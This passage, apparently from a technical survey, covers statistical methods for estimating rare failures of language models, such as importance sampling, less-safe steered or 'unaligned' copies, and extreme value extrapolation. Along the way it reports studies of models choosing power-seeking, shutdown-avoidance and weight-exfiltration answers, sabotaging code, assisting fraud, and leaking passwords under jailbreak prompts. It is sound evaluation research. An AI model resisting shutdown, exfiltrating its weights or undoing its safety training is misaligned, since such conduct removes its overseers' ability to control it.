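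Researchers who publish failures found in adversarial scenarios usually caution that these are limited evidence of real-world behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, and presents them as early warning signs from constructed scenarios. Anthropic likewise calls evaluations such as Petri only proxies for real-world misalignment.

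A failure found through adversarial testing can matter even if the situation that triggers it is rare in ordinary use. A malicious user who learns about a vulnerable prompt can send it as often as they like, so its past frequency doesn't predict its future frequency. For accidents, a known failure sets a lower limit on the overall failure rate if the tester knows how often that exact situation arises. For example, if a hesitating pedestrian appears in one drive out of 50,000 and the car always hits them, the car fails in at least one drive out of 50,000.

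### "We found none, so it is safe"

The rule of three bounds the failure rate in deployment only when the runs are sampled from ordinary use, so an adversarial search that finds no failures gives no such bound. If a model behaved well in all 362 Petri conversations, the rule would give an upper bound of about 0.8%, but only for Petri's mix of scenarios and only if the conversations were independent.

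A search that finds no faults is more reassuring if it was likely to find any that existed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a particular fault before the search. If the search detects such faults 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 9%. If it detects them only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%.

Testers can measure this detection rate by planting faults, as Gupta and colleagues did with ten odd behaviours. But planted faults are often easier to find than natural ones. The models in that study had instructions to misbehave, whereas a natural fault that appears in one scenario out of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of turning up in a suite of 50.

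Corso and colleagues describe another way to judge a search that finds no failures: measuring how much of the space of situations it covered. One measure is the size of the largest untested region. Measuring coverage is practical for a few physical quantities, but 20 features with ten possible values each give 10^20 combinations. It also assumes that similar situations have similar risks. For language models, two wordings of the same question can differ in risk by several orders of magnitude, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

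### Turning a find into a rate

To calculate how much a discovered failure adds to the overall failure rate, a developer needs to know how often that kind of situation arises in deployment and how often the system fails when it does. Schwettmann notes that Transluce's search methods do not measure how often such situations arise. She suggests measuring behaviour directly on user data where it is available, or building realistic simulations of users.

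Suppose an auditor finds that a hospital's agent sometimes deletes live records when someone asks it to clear a test database with a very similar name. Such requests appear in one in every 20,000 sessions in the hospital's logs. The developer reruns 300 of these requests on a copy of the system, and the agent deletes the live records in 6 of them, or 2%. This fault therefore adds 0.02/20,000, or one in a million sessions, to the failure rate. Because the estimate is based on only 6 failures, its 95% range is about 0.4 to 2 in a million.

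The 300 requests have to be a fair sample of those in the logs. If the auditor picks the wordings that work best, the 2% will be too high.

The developer still doesn't know how often the agent fails in ways the search missed. If 300,000 ordinary sessions contain no other kind of deletion, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 such failures per million sessions, which is ten times the estimated contribution of the fault the auditor found.

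## Importance sampling for language models

Testers apply importance sampling to a self-driving car by altering the traffic around it. With a language model, they can alter either the prompts or the answers. They alter the prompts to estimate the failure rate across a stated mix of prompts. To estimate the elicitation probability for one prompt, they keep that prompt fixed and draw the answers from a different model.

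Importance weights are harder to get for prompts than for answers. A tester who alters the prompts has to know how likely each one was in the original mix, and nobody knows this exactly for real users. For answers, the model calculates a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer.

### Altering the prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling over prompts on very small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model ranks a chosen token first after a random prompt. The models ran at temperature zero, so the prompt was the only source of randomness. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or fragments of Python code ending in a colon, with every token drawn independently.

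To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs, so plain sampling would usually have missed the target.

Researchers have tried two forms of importance sampling on language models. One uses gradients to measure how much each possible token in each position raises the target output's score, then makes the tokens that raise it more common in the sampled prompts. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only together.

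They compared the importance sampling methods with activation extrapolation, which runs ordinary prompts instead of searching for ones that produce the target. It records the model's activations or output scores and estimates how often more extreme values would occur. The better version splits each prompt's activations into two parts and combines parts from different prompts, so 1,000 prompts yield a million artificial samples. This assumes the two parts are independent.

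Both forms of importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than activation extrapolation. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

This ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, their loss is:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

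Under the loss Wu and Hilton used, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a real tester doesn't have those probabilities, and that importance sampling over prompts often returns zero for the rarest tokens. The paper proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both errors counted about equally, the paper's splitting method beat the strongest older method on two of the three models. When underestimates counted far more, recombining activations could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

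Importance sampling also doesn't work when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. Yet the probability can easily be estimated as one in 2^256 by treating the output as random. A model with a hidden trigger could pose the same difficulty.

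Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic. The tokens in real prompts are not independent, and a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

### Maths questions with repeatable mistakes

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) altered human-readable prompts. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct answers, or one failure in 100,000. The study turned nine school maths problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 equally likely versions, so the original distribution was known exactly. A model answered each question several times, and a wrong or tied majority vote counted as a failure.

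The failures were concentrated on a few values. On a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one example, the model correctly worked out that half of 168 balls is 84, then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn which values to make more common. They combined it with defensive importance sampling, drawing 10 to 50% of the final sample from the original distribution. For Gemini on one template, this reduced the number of runs by a factor of 156, counting the runs used to find the proposal distribution.

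Most other savings were much smaller. With the largest number of votes and 10% ordinary draws, the median saving over 17 combinations of model and template was a factor of about 4.6. The factor of 156 also depended on taking a majority vote over 16 answers. With only four answers, the saving on the same template almost disappeared. Voting removes occasional slips but leaves the mistakes that a model makes nearly every time, so it moves the system closer to the concentrated one described earlier, in which a few prompts cause all the failures.

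The measured failure rates were mostly well above one in 100,000, but the test could still distinguish between models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equally good. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of questions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

Rarer failures would be harder to find this way, because the search learned only from wrong answers and did not measure near misses. If a model failed once in a million questions, even the researchers' largest batch, 100,000 questions, would have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

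### A less safe copy as the proposal

A tester can alter the answers by drawing them from a deliberately less safe copy of the model. Safety training often makes a harmful answer unlikely without removing the model's ability to write it. A copy with some of that training undone can therefore give harmful answers often, in much the same words as the original model would.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, and a modified copy does so half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original, each has an importance weight of 1/5,000. If 50 of 100 answers sampled from the copy are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × (1/5,000)/100, or one in 10,000.

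In practice, the copy makes some harmful answers much more common and others only slightly more common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the two sources of error in the estimate:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here n is the number of answers, r is the share of the copy's answers that are failures, and D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the copy's mix of failures differs from the original model's. If r is 0.5 and the two mixes are identical, D is zero and 100 answers give a relative error of 10%, however rare failures are in the original model. If D is 9 instead, the same precision requires 1,900 answers.

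### Why long answers are difficult

The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio for each token:

weight = product over all tokens of (probability under the original model / probability under the copy)

Small differences between the two models multiply over a long answer. Suppose each token's ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, independently of the others. Each ratio has average 1 and variance 0.01, so each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.01. After L tokens, the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by 1.01^L.

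| Tokens in the answer | Effective sample size, as a share of the answers |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 440 million |

At 1,000 tokens, the average weight is still 1, but the typical weight is about 0.007. Half of the total weight comes from fewer than one answer in 1,000. A test with a few hundred answers will probably contain none of these, and its estimate will then be far too low. The table covers all answers, but the weights of the failures spread out in the same way if their token ratios vary as much.

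*Mixing* brings the copy closer to the original by averaging the two models' probabilities for each next token. If the original model makes up half of the mixture, no single ratio can exceed 2. But ten such ratios can still multiply to 1,024, so a long answer can still have a very large weight. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer would cap the answer's weight at 2, but the test could still miss rare failures.

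With *switching*, the copy writes only the opening and the original model writes the rest. Every ratio after the switch is exactly 1, so the length of the remaining text doesn't matter. Even if the ratio for each token has a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.01, an opening of 20 tokens leaves an effective sample size of about 15% of the samples drawn. This works well when the first few words decide whether the model refuses. It would do little for an agent that makes its fatal mistake hours into a task.

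*Regularisation* applies when the tester trains the copy. As in preference training, a KL penalty keeps the copy close to the original model while it learns to fail more often. The copy may learn only a few ways to fail if the penalty is too weak, and will hardly fail if it is too strong.

### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* repeatedly sampled five open-weight models' answers to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. It compared one answer at temperature zero with 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A small language model trained for the task judged which answers were harmful.

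| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few tries, but to more after about 1,000 tries.

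If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear in the last column. It was evidently more reliable than that on Olmo's answers, since for 82% of the requests it flagged none of the 10,000 answers. The other models write differently, so false alarms may explain part of their higher figures.

The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the same probabilities from fewer answers. They made the less safe copy by activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They found a direction associated with refusing by comparing the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Partly removing that direction made the model refuse less often.

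The paper combines steering with mixing and switching, and uses the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of each. This search used a tenth of the requests, and the resulting copy was used for all of them. With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling overall, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. These figures don't include the answers used in the search for the copy.

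The method also worked for sycophancy and for hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an imaginary animal. The saving was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

However, the reference values are imprecise for requests with a one in 10,000 probability of a harmful answer. Such a request produces only one harmful answer in 10,000 samples on average, and a single harmful answer is compatible with a true probability from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, so the comparison does not cover the rarest failures.

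Some of the method's estimates are far too small to check by plain sampling. It estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer five times in a trillion to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 1.5 times in 1,000 to a rewording of the same question. The first estimate may be correct, or the steered copy may have failed to produce the harmful answers that Phi-4 itself is most likely to give.

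Plain sampling supported the larger estimates. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 answers each to the original and to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the originals and 31% of the rewordings.

### Training a model to fail

Steering towards harmful answers requires examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect if it almost never happens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* instead trains the copy with a substitute goal that provides a training signal before any failure has occurred. If the failure is an agent deleting a database without permission, the substitute could be the probability of a delete command. Training on this goal may also make harmless deletions more likely, but they only waste some samples. A substitute that leaves out a common way of deleting data is more dangerous, because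 the copy may then almost never produce those failures and the estimate will be too low.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The current copy writes a batch of answers.
2. The program calculates how to change the copy's weights to raise the substitute goal.
3. It subtracts a penalty for every token at which the copy's probabilities differ from the original model's.
4. It strengthens the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, and relaxes it if they are more even than necessary.

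The researchers tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events required a particular token to appear within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three tokens to appear, or a profanity score to exceed a threshold.

The token events allow unusually good checks, even at probabilities of one in a billion. At every step of an ordinary run, the model calculates the probability that the target token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears or the run ends gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the token appears in a run. Runs in which it never appears still contribute to the estimate. For the rarest events, the reported relative error of these reference values is about 1%.

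The methods were compared by how many samples each needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For 50-token events on GPT-2 with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, plain sampling needed about 92 million answers, while Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 after training. Training used another 38,400 answers and more computation per answer, which reduced the overall saving to a factor of about 950. For events in this probability range, the average saving was a factor of more than 800 at all three lengths and every accuracy level shown.

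The method saved much less computation for events that required three tokens. For the rarest of these, at about one in 800,000, it used 35 times less computation than plain sampling. For the most common ordered combination, at about one in 390, it used roughly 60 times more computation than plain sampling because of training. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for comparable single-token events.

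A factor of ten is a loose standard for a safety decision, since the same estimate could mean 300 or 30,000 failures a day. An estimate that accurate is still far more informative than a test that finds no failures. With a comparable computing budget, the method that Dorman and colleagues used for unreadable stories found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

These tests are strong evidence that importance sampling can reach one-in-a-billion events in short text, but weaker evidence about realistic failures, because the substitute goals were unusually good. The program could make a token appear by directly raising that token's probability, but nobody has an equally direct formula for an agent misleading its user.

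### Extrapolating from a less safe version

A tester can also estimate a rare failure rate without reweighting any answers. Logit-path extrapolation, a method from 2026, mixes the tested model with a less safe version in different proportions. The tester measures the failure rate in mixtures where failures are more common and extends the trend to the tested model alone. Suppose the failure rate is 10% when the tested model makes up 40% of the mixture, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%. The trend gives 0.01%, or one in 10,000, for the tested model alone.

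The trend can mislead if the two versions fail in different ways. Suppose the failure is insulting the user. The original model calls the user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million. The less safe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". As the tester adds more of the less safe version, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so the trend suggests a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million. Reweighting answers from the less safe version would give the same underestimate, because nearly all the insults in the sample would be "numbskull".

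*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) introduces a version that needs failure measurements at only one point. It uses two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), one from before some safety training and one from after. ALE calculates how the training changed the log probability of each possible next token, then reverses that change and continues past the earlier checkpoint until failures are common.

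In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens. An ordinary equality test counted as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. Reversing the training past the earlier checkpoint by 4.5 times the size of the original change produced 124 failures in 1,024 answers.

ALE chooses this point without judging any answers, by measuring how far the model's output has moved from that of the earlier checkpoint. It then calculates how quickly the probability of each failed answer changes with further amplification. The average over all the failures gives the slope of the trend, s, and the estimate is:

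estimated failure rate = measured failure rate × exp(−s × distance in steps)

Suppose the slope s is 1.8. The later checkpoint is 5.5 steps away, so its estimated failure rate is 12.1% × exp(−9.9), or about six in a million. This estimate is sensitive to the slope. If the true average slope over those steps were 2.0, the rate would be a third as high.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. The tests covered only one base model and short pieces of code, and some direct counts included as few as five failures.

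They also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling, which shows what happens when the amplified model fails differently from the original. The table gives four results from the longer coding tasks. "Overlap" is the share of the original failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Coding task | Directly measured rate | Overlap | Extrapolated estimate / direct rate | Reweighted estimate / direct rate |
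|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, later checkpoint | 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 502, later checkpoint | 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 329, earlier checkpoint | 1 in 260 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 326, later checkpoint | 1 in 11,000 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |

When the overlap was low, reweighting could underestimate the rate by a factor of 77. Extrapolation was closer in those cases, though one of its estimates was about eight times too low. When the overlap was high, reweighting was usually more accurate. A tester cannot use the overlap to choose between the two methods, because calculating it requires the rare failures that the test is meant to avoid collecting. However, a large disagreement between the two estimates is a warning that at least one of them is inaccurate.

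### Longer runs and access to the model

The best tests that the answer-altering methods have passed used short outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives formulas for two longer cases but does not test them. For a model that reasons before answering, the weight has to include every reasoning token, even if the judge reads only the answer. For a conversation, the tester needs a simulated user. The user's messages cancel out of the weight if the simulator responds to the same conversation in the same way under both models, but every token the model writes still contributes to it.

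This would be difficult for an agent that writes 100,000 tokens in one run. Keeping an effective sample size of 10% would require a variance of at most 0.000023 per token, so a typical ratio could differ from 1 by only about half a percent. A copy that close to the original at every step might not fail much more often. A useful copy would have to differ almost only at the few decisions that lead to the failure, and the tester would need to know those decisions or find them through training.

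Weighted Ensemble sampling, the splitting method of Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem because it doesn't need token ratios, but it still depends on a good score.

The methods also require different kinds of access, which determines who can use them.

| Method | What the tester needs | Rarest failures checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts, Wu and Hilton | The model's weights and a known distribution of prompts | About 1 in a billion |
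| Altered maths questions, Kim and colleagues | Only the model's answers and a known distribution of questions | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Activation steering | The model's weights and examples of the behaviour | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment | The model's weights and a substitute goal | About 1 in a billion |
| ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues | All next-token probabilities from two checkpoints | A few in 100,000 |

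A developer has all of this access to its own models. Outside researchers have the weights of open-weight models, but they can use ALE only if both checkpoints are available. An outside tester who sees only a commercial model's answers can still vary the questions, as Kim and colleagues did, but cannot calculate the importance weight of an answer. To make that calculation possible, the developer would have to run the test itself or give the tester access to the token probabilities.

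## Extrapolating from the worst cases observed

Importance sampling requires a way to make failures common. Without one, a developer can measure how close the riskiest ordinary queries come to causing a failure, then extrapolate to a much larger number of queries. This method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates rare extremes from the largest values observed.

### Predicting a flood

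Suppose engineers have 50 years of records for a river and want to estimate its 1,000-year flood, the level it exceeds in one year out of 1,000 on average. The river rose above 4 metres in 10 of the 50 years and above 5 metres in only one, so floods above 5 metres were ten times rarer. If floods become ten times rarer with each further metre, the river exceeds 6 metres about once in 500 years and 6.3 metres about once in 1,000.

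That estimate depends on the shape of the tail beyond the records. Extreme value theory narrows the possibilities because, under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution once rescaled. One type arises from tails with an upper limit and another from heavy tails, which thin out slowly. The Gumbel type lies between them and arises from tails like the river's, with its steady tenfold drop per metre. The table shows one tail of each type, fitted to the same two facts about the river.

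| Assumed tail | 1,000-year flood | Million-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of 5.5 metres | 5.4 metres | 5.5 metres |
| Ten times rarer with each metre | 6.3 metres | 9.3 metres |
| Heavy tail (power law) | 6.7 metres | 13 metres |

All three tails match the records, and their predictions move further apart as the extrapolation gets longer.

Choosing the wrong extrapolation method can be disastrous. Simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern about daily rainfall in Venezuela. In December 1999, more than 410 mm fell in a day, almost three times the previous record, and an estimated 30,000 people died. In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) used more of the data and allowed for more uncertainty, which made such a day look much more plausible.

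### From water levels to elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, applies the same idea to language models. Queries replace years, and each query's elicitation probability (its chance of producing a harmful answer) replaces the water level. If 1,000 queries all get harmless answers, a test that records only pass or fail gives them the same result, even though their elicitation probabilities may differ widely.

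The paper calls its procedure the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Draw a set of evaluation queries from the distribution expected in deployment, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. Pair each one with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, that share is 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
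4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the extended line never gives a probability above 1. The researchers assume that the line is straight. They motivate this assumption by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as its training grows, and then test it on data.

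### From 1,000 queries to a million

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. Suppose that among 1,000 evaluation queries the highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 and the tenth highest is 10^−8. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% changes the exponent from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in queries gives a rough forecast that can be worked out by hand from just these two points.

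| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The riskiest query in a million would cause a failure about once in 340 tries, although no query in the test caused one more than once in a million tries.

The forecast is very sensitive to the points used to fit the line. If the tenth-highest probability were 10^−9, the line would climb faster and the forecast would be 1 in 60. If it were 10^−7, the forecast would be 1 in 6,000. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

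The same line gives forecasts of three quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the n queries | 1 in 340 |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, here 50% | 1 in 25 trillion |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once | 2.5% |

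Here the aggregate risk is about eight times the worst-query risk, because many queries with lower probabilities add to it. A developer who looked only for queries that fail routinely would find almost none in a million queries and miss this risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first tested forecasts of misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. In most of these tests, they defined a failure as the model producing one particular sentence that contained a key fact, because they could calculate that sentence's probability without sampling.

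They then split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolations covered nearly three orders of magnitude. For aggregate risk, they simulated up to 500,000 queries by reusing the same 100,000.

In a second group of tests, on misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and moving its weights or important information elsewhere. Here the 100,000 "queries" were system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and the forecasts were of how likely the riskiest prompt was to make it choose the misaligned answer.

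For comparison, the researchers used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates mainly from ordinary queries. The table converts the paper's average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method off by a factor of | Log-normal baseline off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
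| Misuse, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The Gumbel-tail method clearly beat the baseline on misuse, where the true probabilities spanned tens of orders of magnitude. Its advantage on misaligned actions was less consistent. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods forecast the risk from the worst query about equally well.

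In its summary of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic highlights that 86% of misuse forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were correct to within a factor of ten. The average error for 1,000 evaluation queries and the same deployment size was a factor of 16. Both figures can be true only if some of the remaining forecasts were off by factors in the hundreds.

Forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Even a perfect forecast of the one-in-n level would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it. The method therefore tends to overestimate, which is usually the safer error.

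A smaller experiment used a more realistic definition of failure. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in each answer. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation. But these deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and 100 to 500 answers per query are too few to measure very small probabilities.

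### Held-out queries instead of real deployments

These tests compared forecasts with failures in simulated deployments, not real ones. Each simulated deployment was a set of held-out queries from the same generator as the evaluation queries, so the two sets matched by design. The researchers kept the simulated deployments small enough to measure, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean generating that many.

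Going from 1,000 test queries to the roughly 3 billion messages that ChatGPT receives in a day means extrapolating over six and a half orders of magnitude, more than twice as far as in any of the researchers' tests. The flood table shows how far equally good fits can diverge over such a distance, even though the line on the researchers' logarithmic plot would need to be only somewhat longer. They also suggest using the method for monitoring, with new forecasts as queries arrive, which would let a developer compare each forecast with what happened next.

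### When the evaluation misses a rare group

The main objection is that the riskiest queries in deployment may be of a kind missing from the evaluation. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these. The ten highest scores can then lie on a straight line, and the forecasts for a million queries will still be a worst-query risk of 1 in 340 and an aggregate risk of 2.5%. But the deployment will include about 100 queries that use the trick, and about 50 of them will cause failures.

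Hydrologists have the same problem with floods. USGS's *Interagency Flood-Typing and Mixed Population Studies* explains that US guidelines generally assume that similar processes cause each year's largest flood, but snowmelt and hurricanes can produce floods that behave differently. Fifty years of data on snowmelt floods would therefore be of little use in predicting the flood from a river's first recorded hurricane.

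Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analyse the forecast error mathematically and separate it into several parts:

- *Rank error* comes from fitting a line to a few random points. With ten points it usually makes the forecast too high on average, even if the true tail is perfectly straight.
- *Curvature error* arises when the true tail bends. A tail that thins out faster than the line makes the forecast too high, and one that thins out more slowly makes it too low.
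- *Occupancy error* arises when the deployment contains a rare, risky group that the evaluation missed. It makes the forecast too low.

A remainder covers whatever these terms leave out, such as a score that reaches a ceiling.

The rank error is fairly small. If the tail is straight and the deployment is ten times the size of the evaluation set, the error raises the forecast by about as much as assuming a deployment 2.2 times larger. This increase does not protect against a missed group whose failure probability is hundreds of times higher.

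Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. When they extrapolated from 5,000 prompts to 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including answer length and a toxicity rating. They suspect that some of these scores flatten near an upper limit while the fitted line keeps rising, but their checks were inconclusive.

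The direction of the error also depended on the size of the evaluation set. One score was the probability that an answer began with a word from a list of offensive terms. The average forecast for this score was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000, although the deployment was ten times larger than the evaluation set in each case.

Another test used a similar score for eleven untuned models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with only 44 evaluation prompts from conversations marked as toxic. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the highest actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no steady trend as models got larger. Because the evaluation set was so small, these factors don't apply directly to a test with thousands of prompts, but they show that a developer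 cannot count on the method to err on the safe side.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. At each training step, their method splits a pool of tasks at random into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set. It fits the line to the evaluation set and compares its predictions with the highest scores in the deployment set:

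forecastability loss = sum of weight × (forecast score − actual score)²

The sum covers the ranks beyond the evaluation set's reach and weights each order of magnitude of deployment size equally. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

A model can also become more predictable by getting worse, because a forecast that overestimated its failures becomes accurate if it fails more often. Schwarzer and Niekum observed this, so they block any contribution to an update that would raise a task's risk. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

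Their first experiment was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The system prompt contained a secret one-token password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most user prompts were hand-written jailbreaks of moderate difficulty, but a few ended in text that a program had optimised to extract the password. These dangerous prompts were so rare that an evaluation set almost never contained one, while a deployment set almost always did.

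On passwords the model had not seen in training, forecastability training cut the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold, while training the model directly to avoid leaks cut it less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training reduced the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but forecastability training changed the model's ordinary behaviour less than a hundredth as much.

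In the second experiment, an agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps and the rest had none. The risk score was regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible. Forecastability training cut the worst regret to less than a third of its original value. The squared forecast error fell 14-fold, about the same as with direct training. With a simple correction fitted to past forecast errors, it fell 52-fold for forecastability training and 26-fold for direct training.

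These results show that training can change the shape of a tail, but the final tests used the same kinds of rare task as the training pools, with new passwords but no new kind of attack. A developer who doesn't know about a group of dangerous queries can't put it in the training pool, and that is when the forecast most needs improving.

The method has also been hard to extend. A first run of the password game with an 8-billion-parameter model improved the forecast only 1.4-fold, partly because the model leaked the password so often that failures were no longer rare. Forecasts improved in all 12 runs with natural prompts from WildChat, but training had ruined the models. Many of the replies Schwarzer and Niekum checked consisted of asterisks, and they do not count those runs as evidence for the method.

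### Trusting the tail or trusting the proposal

Extrapolation can forecast failures that have never happened, whereas importance sampling has to produce them. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that producing many failures may be unacceptable when each one does real damage. If an agent might delete hospital records, for example, a tester needs a safe copy of the system to use importance sampling. To extrapolate, the tester needs only the probability of the deletion command when the agent could give it.

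Extrapolation assumes that the tail keeps its shape far beyond the data. Importance sampling doesn't need this assumption, but its proposal distribution has to cover every important kind of failure. Both methods can fail if there is a hidden group of dangerous queries.

With importance sampling, a tester who suspects that a group of queries causes failures can make those queries more common in the proposal distribution. Adding them to the evaluation set for an extrapolation would make them look more common than they are in deployment, unless the tester reweighted them. Both methods also assume that the mix of queries in deployment is known and stays the same.

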